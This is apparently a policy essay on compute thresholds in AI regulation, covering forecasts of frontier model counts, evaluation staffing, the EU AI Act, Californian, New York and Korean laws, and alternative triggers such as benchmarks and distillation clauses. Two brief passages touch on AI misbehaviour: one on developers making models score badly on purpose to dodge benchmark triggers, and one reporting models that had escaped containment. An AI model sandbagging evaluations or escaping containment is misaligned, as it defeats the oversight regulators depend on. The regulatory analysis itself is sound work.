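Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed various cutoffs by the end of 2028. They assume that the compute available for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year and that 30% to 40% of it goes into training released models. They then divide this compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets, are:

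| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Total above 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the end of the year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models within tenfold of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

If testers evaluate each model once, the yearly increase in models above the cutoff matters more to them than the total. In 2028 the median total rises by 48 for a cutoff of 10^25 and by 34 for a cutoff of 10^26, so raising the cutoff tenfold would cut that year's evaluations by less than a third. Testing only models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest would cut them by about two-thirds.

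Suppose that a team of five needs two months to evaluate each model. Evaluating 48 models a year would take 40 people, and evaluating 15 would take about 13. IFP's proposed budget for monitoring and evaluation at the US government's testing centre would pay for 39 people, which is close to the larger number. A lack of staff would make it hard to evaluate every model above 10^25, but a government could employ that many people.

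The early evidence fits the forecast. Epoch AI had counted 24 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024 and about 30 by mid-April 2025, two of them above 10^26. At that pace, the count would have reached about 45 by the end of 2025, matching Kumar and Manning's median forecast. But this evidence covers only the first few months of a four-year forecast.

Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its 90% interval. This is weaker evidence for the forecast than they claim, because they had used data from the same years to build the model. Their counts may also differ from the number of models a regulator would have to evaluate. The database includes only notable models, so the true counts are probably higher, especially well below the frontier. But a European or American regulator would not evaluate models that are available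 only elsewhere.

Erben and colleagues are much less certain about the numbers. Their forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP, and the count had already passed 25 by April 2025. A regulator hiring testers based on that range could hire far too many or far too few.

Lowering the cutoff below 10^25 FLOP would cover many more models. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, 4 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023, 19 had exceeded 10^24 and 54 had exceeded 10^23. A cutoff of 10^24 instead of 10^25 would have meant nearly five times as many evaluations. If the number of models rose evenly between those two cutoffs, a cutoff 5.5 times lower than 10^25 would have roughly tripled the number of evaluations.

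### The case for a high cutoff

Evaluations are a heavier burden for small developers. Transformer calls for a cutoff that slowly rises, so that only a handful of the largest companies have to comply. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a final training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $0.7 million. A laboratory trial like the $1.9 million one would cost nearly three times as much as that run.

This is a strong objection to requiring the same thorough evaluation of every flagged model. A lower cutoff makes more sense if testers start with a cheap question set and reserve expensive trials for models that do well on it. The government could also pay for the evaluations, which would protect small companies but would not change the thresholds, because the formulas count the cost of an evaluation no matter who pays.

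Being flagged can itself be costly. Under the AI Act, crossing the 10^25 cutoff brings other duties besides an evaluation. Customers may also avoid a model the government has singled out, and Kumar and Manning note that rules of this kind could make companies less willing to release models above the cutoff. In the invented example, if reporting, security and lost business cost 3 for every flagged model, the testing threshold would rise from 1.6% to 4.9%. If they cost 6.8, there would be no reason to evaluate before acting.

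A regulator can keep these burdens small by requiring little before the evaluation and lifting any precautions soon after a model passes. A lower cutoff may also reduce the stigma of being flagged, because a flagged model is less likely to be dangerous. In the population of 1,000 models, that chance falls from 25% at the original cutoff to 11% at the lower one, so customers would have less reason to avoid a flagged model. But if the law attaches the same heavy duties to every model above the cutoff, the case for lowering it no longer holds.

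Erben and colleagues object for a different reason. They want the cutoff to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they argue that a much lower one would capture many older models and could overwhelm regulators without reliably identifying the most advanced ones. They would therefore lower it only as a last resort and use other regulatory tools for capabilities that spread to smaller models.

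Their target makes sense for an agency with few testers that wants early warning of new capabilities. If testers can evaluate only 15 models a year, each smaller model they evaluate takes the place of a larger one that is probably more dangerous. But the number of testers is partly a political choice, and the figure of 10 to 20 is not based on an estimate of how many models are dangerous. Regulators could also apply a lower cutoff only to new models, although Erben and colleagues warn that rules based on development dates would complicate the system.

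Transformer's argument for a rising cutoff concerns only the first appearance of a dangerous capability. The essay leaves open whether regulators should eventually lower the cutoff to catch smaller models that acquire the capability later.

### Moving the cutoff over time

Heim and Koessler discuss several reasons to change a cutoff, which the formulas help to separate. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they raise the probability that a model trained with a given amount of compute is dangerous. Better defences reduce the harm a dangerous model can do, which reduces the gain from imposing obligations and is a reason to raise the cutoff. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the pace of algorithmic progress as the fastest rate at which the cutoff might have to fall. If society adapts quickly enough, the cutoff could stay where it is or even rise.

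Cheaper chips let more developers train a model above the cutoff but don't make a model of a given size more dangerous. A regulator might still raise the cutoff to spare small companies, but Heim and Koessler point out that this means accepting more risk. The AI Act lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons for changing its cutoff, which they think may reflect a misunderstanding.

Evaluation results are the best reason to move a cutoff, but testers need many of them. Transformer suggests raising the cutoff if no model above it proves dangerous. If 15 models in a row passed a perfect evaluation, the regulator could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 18% of such models are dangerous. Lowering that limit to the testing threshold of 1.6% would take about 180 clean results, more than the median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. This calculation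 is too pessimistic if danger rises with compute, because clean results for the largest models are then also evidence about smaller ones trained in similar ways, though not about a small model trained on unusually dangerous data.

A lawmaker can also tie the cutoff to the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute used for the largest known model. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator resets the cutoff every three months based on the largest model at that time. The main advantage is a steady workload, with a median of 14 to 16 new models a year throughout their forecast. The number still depends on how far below the largest model the cutoff is set. For 2027, the median is 8 new models within about threefold of the largest, 16 within tenfold and 24 within about thirtyfold.

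A cutoff set at a tenth of the largest known model's training compute has a weakness, because a single company can move it. If the largest known model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the cutoff would be 3 × 10^25. If someone then trained a model with 3 × 10^27, the cutoff would jump to 3 × 10^26, and new models at the previous frontier would only just be flagged, even though they would be as capable as before. Erben and colleagues also worry that developers could influence the cutoff by choosing when to disclose large training runs. They suggest tying it to the overall growth trend of frontier models, which is harder for one company to distort.

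Whether a cutoff should be fixed or move with the frontier depends on what the regulator is looking for. A regulator looking for new capabilities can raise the cutoff as the frontier advances, but one looking for a fixed level of capability needs to lower it as algorithms improve, unless defences improve enough to compensate. A regulator worried about both could thoroughly evaluate new models near the frontier and use a lower fixed cutoff for cheaper tests of one or two specific capabilities.

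The cutoff will need regular review whichever design lawmakers choose. Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months whether it needs to change, while Erben and colleagues suggest formal reviews twice a year and continuous monitoring by a permanent expert body. Large training runs take two to six months, so a developer could start training a model below the cutoff and find it above the cutoff on release if the cutoff is lowered during training. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing the expected range of future cutoffs to reduce such surprises. The surprise also matters much less if crossing the cutoff only triggers an evaluation. The developer can then finish the model as planned and would face further obligations only if testers found a dangerous capability.

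## Do existing laws evaluate before they impose duties?

Existing laws mostly impose duties before a model is evaluated. Under the main laws that use a compute cutoff, crossing it brings several duties at once, and any required evaluation is one of them. The result can change which safeguards the developer needs, but a clean result rarely ends the other duties.

| Instrument | Cutoff (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers | Does an evaluation change the duties? | Below the cutoff |
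|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation, mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Yes for mitigation, rarely for the rest | Lighter duties for general-purpose models |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, as an indicator | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | No | Usually only rules on particular uses |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Reports on training plans, security and test results | No | No reports, except for some biological models |
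| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; a safety framework for large companies | Only through the company's own framework | No duties under this law |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | Much the same as in California | Only through the company's own framework | No duties under this law |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26, plus other conditions | Risk assessment, mitigation, incident monitoring | Probably only the mitigation | Rules on labelling and on high-impact uses |

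### Crossing the line in Europe

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and therefore treats it as posing "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the official text as of 27 July 2026, still has this cutoff. A law amending the AI Act took effect that day, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

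Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer's first duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the cutoff. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts, so the notice may arrive before there is a model to test. The notice must state the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer reached it.

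*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out four more duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The Act imposes all four together, whereas under the two-step design only the evaluation would follow directly from the amount of compute.

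According to the guidelines, these duties apply from the moment the model meets the legal condition. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The model crosses the cutoff halfway through, before anyone can evaluate the finished version, but the developer already has to guard it against theft. This is reasonable because a stolen model can't be recalled. Heim and Koessler would let the developer drop such precautions after a clean evaluation, but under the guidelines, risk assessment and mitigation should continue throughout the model's life, including for later versions the same developer makes from it.

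A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument, and safeguards don't count in the model's favour.

The Commission mainly compares the model with the most advanced ones rather than checking whether it has a dangerous capability. The duties could therefore still apply to a model as good as the best of its time, even if testers found nothing dangerous.

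The developer normally arranges the evaluation itself. The European Commission writes in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand access to a model for its own tests. It can require further safeguards, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or ask the developer to withdraw the model. But it prefers to start with technical discussions and reserves these powers for when discussions are not enough. An official evaluation is therefore a way to enforce duties that already apply.

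### Between 10^23 and 10^25

Under a second European cutoff, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The European Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

This cutoff works more like a first test than the higher one does. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP on a broad range of text is probably general-purpose, but one trained with the same compute only to transcribe speech is not. A model below 10^23 can also count if it is unusually versatile. A model's abilities can therefore override the compute figure in either direction. But this second step assesses versatility, so regulators learn little from it about how dangerous a model is.

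Developers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission says that those releasing a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties. None of these duties includes testing the model for dangerous capabilities. The developer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which took an estimated 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train before post-training, would have no duties beyond these unless the Commission designated the model individually.

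Other parts of the Act don't depend on compute. Software that helps decide who gets a loan can count as high-risk because of how people use it, even if its model is tiny. The July 2026 amendments postponed most of these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

### How the Code of Practice grades safeguards

The Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks but barely specifies how much mitigation is enough. The Code of Practice gives most of the detail. It is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance and says that most of the relevant developers have signed it.

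Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories define risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and decide in advance which tiers are acceptable and with what safeguards. They then evaluate the model and place it in a tier. If the risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold back its release until the risk is acceptable.

Suppose two models are each trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and testers find that the first gives a novice no useful help with a pathogen while the second gives a great deal. The first model's developer may need little beyond its usual safeguards, but the second's might have to filter dangerous questions, limit access to vetted users or delay the release. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* gives a real example of restricted access, in which Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos model only to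 selected partners to reduce misuse and give defenders time to adapt. Mondaq considers this the kind of measure the Code suggests.

Some of the Code's other requirements also depend on capability. A signatory doesn't have to meet the security commitments for a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download. It also doesn't need outside testers for a model that is similarly safe to one it has already assessed.

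The Code makes the evaluation matter, as the two-step design requires, but it has two weaknesses as a second stage. Developers define their own tiers, so two companies could respond differently to the same test result. And even a model in the lowest tier still needs a risk assessment, a report to the Commission and monitoring after release.

### Is the European cutoff a filter?

Heim and Koessler think the AI Act uses compute mostly as they recommend. Notification and incident reports give regulators oversight, and evaluations provide the closer scrutiny that a compute filter is meant to trigger. They concede that the mitigation and cybersecurity duties seem to go further than they recommend. But in 2024, before the Code existed, they argued that the Code could and should make safeguards depend on evaluation results. They also consider the developer's right to contest the classification important.

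The other reading is that exceeding the compute cutoff already triggers most of the duties. The text of the Act supports this, since the mitigation and security duties apply even without a bad evaluation. The Commission's guidelines, published a year after Heim and Koessler's paper, strengthened this reading by confirming that a challenge does not suspend the duties. Erben and colleagues likewise list evaluation, mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity as obligations of any developer whose model exceeds the cutoff.

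Under a pure two-step design, the developer of a flagged model that passes every test would have nothing more to do. Under the European rules, that developer can avoid the stronger safeguards and perhaps some of the security measures, but still has to keep assessing the model and report serious incidents.

Heim and Koessler were therefore right about the safeguards, which the Code largely treats as they hoped. The second reading fits the other duties better, because the cutoff determines who has them and the evaluation changes little.

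How much this matters depends on how much work the remaining duties require. They may add little for a company that already tests its models and has a large security team. A small developer whose only flagged model turns out to be harmless would have to set up much of its testing and security from scratch, and passing the evaluation would spare it little of that work.

### Reporting laws in the United States and South Korea

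Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, demanded less of developers. According to Heim and Koessler, it required a company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report its training plans, how it protected the model's parameters, and the results of any red-teaming, along with what it had done in response to those results. The order did not require companies to run these tests or protect the parameters, although a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible.

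The order imposed light duties at the first stage and had no real second stage. A worrying test result triggered no further duties, and the government would have needed other powers to act on it. The order also had little time to work. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the general cutoff, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its cutoff at 10^26 operations and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. A developer above the cutoff must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

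The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it chooses safeguards based on the result. An evaluation can therefore change what a Californian developer must do, but only because the company has promised to respond in a certain way. California does not set a capability level at which particular safeguards become compulsory. A company that promises little has less to comply with, though it must publish its promises.

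The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have given evaluations a larger role by barring developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version instead follows California in requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. It gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

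South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. Its implementing decree sets a cutoff of 10^26 FLOP, but a system must also use leading technology and pose risks that have broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. Developers of such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor incidents and report to the government.

The Korean rule looks serial because a system must meet extra conditions, beyond the compute threshold, before the duties apply. But someone has to judge how serious a system's risks are before the duty to assess them applies. Unless officials test systems themselves, they will probably have to rely on what developers tell them or on public information.

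### Why full duties call for a higher cutoff

A regulator can set a cutoff low if harmless models above it face only an evaluation. That argument gets weaker as more duties apply whatever the evaluation shows. To see how quickly, let s be the share of the obligations that every flagged model has to meet. The rest apply only after a positive evaluation. Suppose the automatic share also brings the same share of the benefit when a model is dangerous. The lowest probability of danger at which flagging a model is worthwhile is then:

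Threshold = (a × H + T) / (a × H + b × B)

On average, a harmless flagged model ends up with a share a = s + (1 − s) × (1 − Sp) of the obligations, and a dangerous one with b = s + (1 − s) × Se. As in the earlier example, B is 100, H is 10, the evaluation costs 0.5, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. The last column again assumes that danger rises in proportion to compute and reaches 9.1% at 10^26 FLOP.

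| Share of obligations that apply automatically | Lowest probability worth flagging | Matching cutoff (FLOP) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.6% | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 25% | 3.9% | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 6.0% | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| 100% | 9.5% | 1.05 × 10^26 |

If half of the obligations are automatic, the cutoff should be about 3.6 times higher than one that triggers only an evaluation. If all of them are automatic, the evaluation can't change which obligations apply, and the threshold is slightly above the 9.1% that applied without an evaluation, because the developer still has to pay for the test. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the right value of s for the AI Act. Incident reporting is probably cheap for a model that causes no incidents, while strong cybersecurity may be expensive.

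Existing laws roughly reverse this logic. The EU attaches heavy duties to its cutoff of 10^25, while the American laws attach lighter ones to a cutoff ten times higher. Regulators may have other reasons for these choices. For example, European regulators may worry more about risk, and American regulators more about burdening companies. But a law that mainly requires reports could reasonably use a cutoff lower than 10^26, and the EU could defend 10^25 more easily if it attached fewer duties to it.

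In Europe, full duties have already created political pressure to raise the cutoff. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it higher to ease the burden on their own companies. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to cross the cutoff within months, and the Commission had not committed to moving it, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The Commission had, however, put a review of the cutoff among its priorities for the year, while giving lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria it uses to designate models individually, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

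Raising the cutoff would remove the evaluation along with the other duties. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026, a move to 10^26 would end the automatic duty to evaluate for about 53 models, minus any not available in Europe. Keeping notification and evaluation at 10^25 and making the other duties depend on the result would give developers much of the same relief. Lawmakers would probably have to amend the Act to do this, because it imposes all these duties together and the Commission's power to adjust the thresholds doesn't obviously let it separate them.

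## What could catch the models that the compute screen misses?

The compute screen in the invented example misses 4 of the 20 dangerous models. Lowering the cutoff would catch some of them. A regulator can also add a second trigger based on something other than training compute, or evaluate some unflagged models directly.

### Adding a second trigger

Under the parallel rule, testers evaluate a model if any one of several first tests flags it. Call the compute screen A and the second trigger B. A dangerous model escapes only if both tests miss it, while a harmless one avoids an evaluation only if both leave it alone. If the tests err independently:

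Combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − SeA) × (1 − SeB)

Combined specificity = SpA × SpB

The combined sensitivity is at least as high as that of the more sensitive trigger, but the combined specificity is no higher than that of the less specific one. The detection ceiling remains, but it now equals the combined sensitivity.

Suppose the second trigger has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 97%. The combined sensitivity is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%, and the combined specificity is 0.95 × 0.97, or about 92%. On average, the two triggers flag 18 dangerous models and 77 harmless ones, so testers evaluate about 95 models instead of 65. With the same 90% accurate evaluation, they find 16.2 dangerous models instead of 14.4 and raise 7.7 false alarms instead of 4.9. Finding each additional dangerous model takes about 17 extra evaluations, compared with about 37 for the lower cutoff in the earlier example,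 which found slightly more dangerous models.

Adding more triggers soon stops being worthwhile. With five of these triggers alongside compute, testers would evaluate about 200 models. The fifth would add 25 of those evaluations and catch about 0.1 dangerous models on average, or roughly one for every 220 evaluations.

Real triggers are unlikely to err independently. Under the serial rule, it slightly raised the number of dangerous models found if both tests tended to detect the same ones. Under the parallel rule, the same overlap is a waste, because the second trigger helps only with dangerous models that the first one misses:

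Combined sensitivity = SeA + (1 − SeA) × P(B flags | dangerous, missed by A)

Three triggers can all have 50% sensitivity and 97% specificity and still differ greatly in how useful they are:

| Dangerous models the second trigger flags | Extra evaluations | Extra dangerous models found | Evaluations per extra find |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 above the cutoff, none below | 28 | 0 | – |
| 8 above, 2 below (independent errors) | 30 | 1.8 | 17 |
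| 6 above, 4 below | 32 | 3.6 | 9 |

A trigger that flagged only the four missed models would have a sensitivity of just 20%, but it would add as much as the one in the last row. A regulator should therefore choose a second trigger by asking which dangerous models are below the cutoff and how they became dangerous. The main candidates suit different kinds of model:

| Second trigger | Missed models it could catch | When it works | Main cost |
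|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap benchmarks | General models with better methods, distillation or post-training | After training | Running the tests and replacing them often |
| Equivalence clause | The same | After training | Legal uncertainty, plus the tests |
| "No more than a year behind" | The same, plus systems with good agent software | After training | Tracking the best systems |
| Distillation clause | Distilled models | Before training | Many harmless small models flagged |
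| Number of users | Widely used models | After release | Monthly reports |
| Individual designation | Any general-purpose model that officials learn about | Usually after release | Expert time for each model |

None of these works well for a specialised biological tool, which needs its own trigger, such as a domain-specific cutoff or a rule about its training data.

### Cheap benchmarks

The most direct way to find a capable model that used little compute is to test it. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest using six existing benchmarks that cover exam questions, mathematics, programming and longer tasks for agents. They combine the scores with principal component analysis, a statistical method that here finds the weighted sum that best captures how models differ. Their example uses four of the benchmarks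 and more than 30 models. They multiply each score, written as a fraction of 1, by a weight: 3.27 for GPQA Diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH level 5 (the hardest part of a mathematics test) and 1.98 for HumanEval (a set of programming problems). They then add the four products and subtract 5.25 to get the model's overall score.

A model that gets 50% on GPQA Diamond, 70% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on MATH level 5 and 90% on HumanEval scores about 1.37. That is above the 0.99 scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Hobbhahn and his co-authors use as an example reference model. They leave the actual choice to the regulator.

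The tests would run in steps to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing. The others take GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, where the illustrative pass marks are 40% and 45%, and only those that do well enough go on to the expensive agent tasks. Like the compute screen, each step limits what the later ones can catch. For example, a model that was poor at exam questions but good at hacking would drop out at the first step.

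As a rule of thumb, Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days. At that limit, running one benchmark on all 935 unflagged models would take $935,000 in fees and about 2,800 working days, or roughly 13 people for a year. The actual totals should be lower, because most developers already run MMLU-Pro. Even at the limit, the fees would be about half the $1.9 million that one laboratory trial cost.

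Heim and Koessler rule out capability evaluations as an initial filter because nobody can run them early in a model's development. The objection is weaker if evaluations serve as a second trigger, since the compute screen has already flagged the largest training runs in advance. But a dangerous model below the compute cutoff would have no special protection until someone tested it, and someone could steal it before then.

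Developers could also score badly on purpose, by training the model to fail or by running the agent tasks with poor software. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions and let regulators use their own score if they get a higher one with the same method. They also mention hidden questions as an option. They expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would take them as a sign of a weak model. This argument is persuasive for a product sold to the public but much less so for a model kept for internal use.

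The larger problem is that the tests are general benchmarks, which show only whether a model is broadly capable. The proposal would also update the tests and the threshold every six months to follow the most advanced models, so models with older dangerous capabilities would drop below the threshold. A regulator looking for a fixed level of capability should keep the same reference model and replace only the tests that have become too easy. Several probably are already, since Hobbhahn and his co-authors thought in 2025 that leading models might have reached the limit of HumanEval.

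### Equivalence clauses and the one-year rule

A law can also treat a model as flagged if it is as capable as models above the cutoff. According to Transformer, various versions of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, required evaluations of models above a compute cutoff, models that cost more than a certain amount and models with capabilities similar to those of models above the cutoff. Transformer calls the last criterion "a bit of a fudge".

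An equivalence clause is circular unless someone measures capability first. A developer with a model below the cutoff has to test it only if it is equivalent, but can't know whether it is equivalent without testing it. The clause therefore needs an inexpensive benchmark, or at least a duty to check when the developer has reason to suspect that the model qualifies.

The clause also has to specify the date of the models used for comparison, because a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2023. If the comparison is with the older model, the required capability stays fixed and the clause catches more small models each year. If it is with current models, the requirement rises as training methods improve, and the clause misses a small model that matches only the older one.

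The AI Act already has something like an equivalence clause. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which officials may assess with benchmarks and other tools. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities, but a model below that cutoff can still qualify if officials find that it has them. However, its capabilities must match those of the most advanced models, so dangerous capabilities that older models already had don't count.

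Brundage and colleagues' one-year rule for deciding which AI developers should undergo independent audits is more precise because it compares performance on a broad set of benchmarks. If the rule covers the five open-weight models compared earlier, it would do so whether or not post-training compute counts. It also applies to whole systems, so it can catch a modest model that becomes highly capable with good agent software and a lot of inference compute.

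The size of the group depends on how fast the field moves. If the best systems improve quickly, many systems will score above last year's best. Brundage and his co-authors acknowledge that few will qualify if progress almost stops, because last year's best score will be close to today's. They also accept that a model trained on unusual data could be dangerous in one area and still score poorly on general tests. For such models they suggest "multiple sufficient thresholds", one for general capability and others for specific risks, which is the same as the parallel rule.

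One proposed remedy for false alarms is triage, in which regulators with technical knowledge quickly exempt models that clearly don't need an audit. Clearing each extra harmless model that a second trigger flags would then cost less than fully evaluating it. But a hasty exemption could also clear a dangerous model by mistake.

### Distilled models

A distillation clause would flag any model trained on the output of a flagged one. It needs no benchmark, and it is the only candidate that works as early as the compute screen, because a developer knows before training begins which model's output it plans to use.

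The clause's weakness is that distillation is so common. Suppose 2 of the 4 missed models learned from flagged models, and so did 60 harmless models below the cutoff. The clause would add 62 evaluations and find 1.8 additional dangerous models, or about 34 evaluations per dangerous model found. If the clause exempted student models trained with less than a minimum amount of compute, and this removed 40 of the harmless models and neither of the dangerous ones, the figure would fall to about 12. The minimum would have to be low, though, or the clause would miss some of the small, capable models it is meant to catch.

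The distillation clause also depends on what developers admit. A company that collected answers from a competitor's online service may not want to say so, and a regulator who looks only at the finished model may be unable to tell. A dishonest developer could evade the clause more easily than a benchmark run by the regulator.

### Counting users

A model can be harmful because millions of people use it, even if it is far from the frontier. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It proposes that large providers report each month how many users sent a given model more than a set number of requests. Providers mostly have these figures already. Download counts and other public substitutes are too loosely related to actual use, and surveys fail because people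 rarely know which model they are talking to.

Reach is a poor trigger for catching models that could cause a catastrophe. Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with risks from bias, such as a popular chatbot's political slant gradually shifting public opinion, and they state that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes". A model that could help someone build a weapon needs only one user to do great harm. The proposal also leaves out people who run a model on their own computers, as a careful attacker would with an open-weight model.

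A user count also catches a model only after many people are using it. The National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026 because it had passed 45 million average monthly users in the Union. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra requirements. The case shows that a user threshold can work in law, but many popular models are probably above the compute cutoff already, so user numbers would add little to a screen for dangerous capabilities.

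### Individual designation in Europe

The other triggers need a measurable threshold, but the European Commission can also designate an individual general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act describes this power as a complement to the cutoff, for models with capabilities or an impact equivalent to those the cutoff captures. *Recital 113* adds models that were not previously known to qualify and models whose developers failed to notify the Commission.

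Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the number of users. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Officials can therefore consider features that a count of training operations leaves out.

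The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 90*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete risk at Union level. An alert needs a simple majority, a justification and the relevant facts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and ask for safeguards, and it may designate it as a model with systemic risk.

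This sequence is closer to the two-step design than the European compute cutoff is, because the Commission can evaluate the model before deciding whether to impose the full duties. The second ground for an alert is also useful because it doesn't require the model to match the most advanced ones. The panel could therefore warn about an older capability that had spread to small models.

But experts can only suspect a model they know something about. If a third of its members agree, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but it has to show that the information is necessary. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can still refuse. The panel may have little information about a closed model below the cutoff before its release. It may have plenty about an open-weight model, but only after anyone can download it.

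It is unclear whether the Commission has used its power to designate a model below the cutoff. It appointed the scientific panel's members only in June 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set concerned safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 2026) reports that the panel helped write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. The item mentions no alert or designation, and these two companies train some of the largest models, so the panel's early work seems to have concentrated on developers the compute screen already covers.

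### Testing models that nothing has flagged

Every trigger with a known threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. If a regulator picks unflagged models at random, developers can't avoid selection by staying under a threshold. A random sample also corrects for verification bias, because it shows how common dangerous models are below the cutoff.

The sample has to be large to show much. A random 100 of the 935 unflagged models has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the four dangerous ones. If the testers make no mistakes and find none, they can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of the unflagged models are dangerous, which could still mean 26 models. With 16 dangerous models above the cutoff, the compute screen's sensitivity could then be anywhere from 38% to 100%.

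Real testers also make mistakes, and because the sample contains so few dangerous models, false alarms matter more than misses. An evaluation with 90% specificity would wrongly label about 10 of the 100 models as dangerous and correctly identify 0.4 dangerous models on average, so about one positive in 27 would be right. Testers would have to recheck every positive with a stricter method before drawing any conclusion about the compute screen.

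Testers can find more by choosing models that look suspicious, for example because they have high benchmark scores, a powerful teacher or unusual training data. Suppose these signs pick out 100 of the 935 models, including 3 of the 4 dangerous ones. A budget of 100 evaluations then gives:

| Models evaluated | Dangerous models found | Evaluations per find |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random sample of all 935 | 0.4 | 260 |
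| All 100 suspicious models | 2.7 | 37 |
| 80 of the suspicious models and 20 of the rest, at random within each group | 2.2 | 46 |

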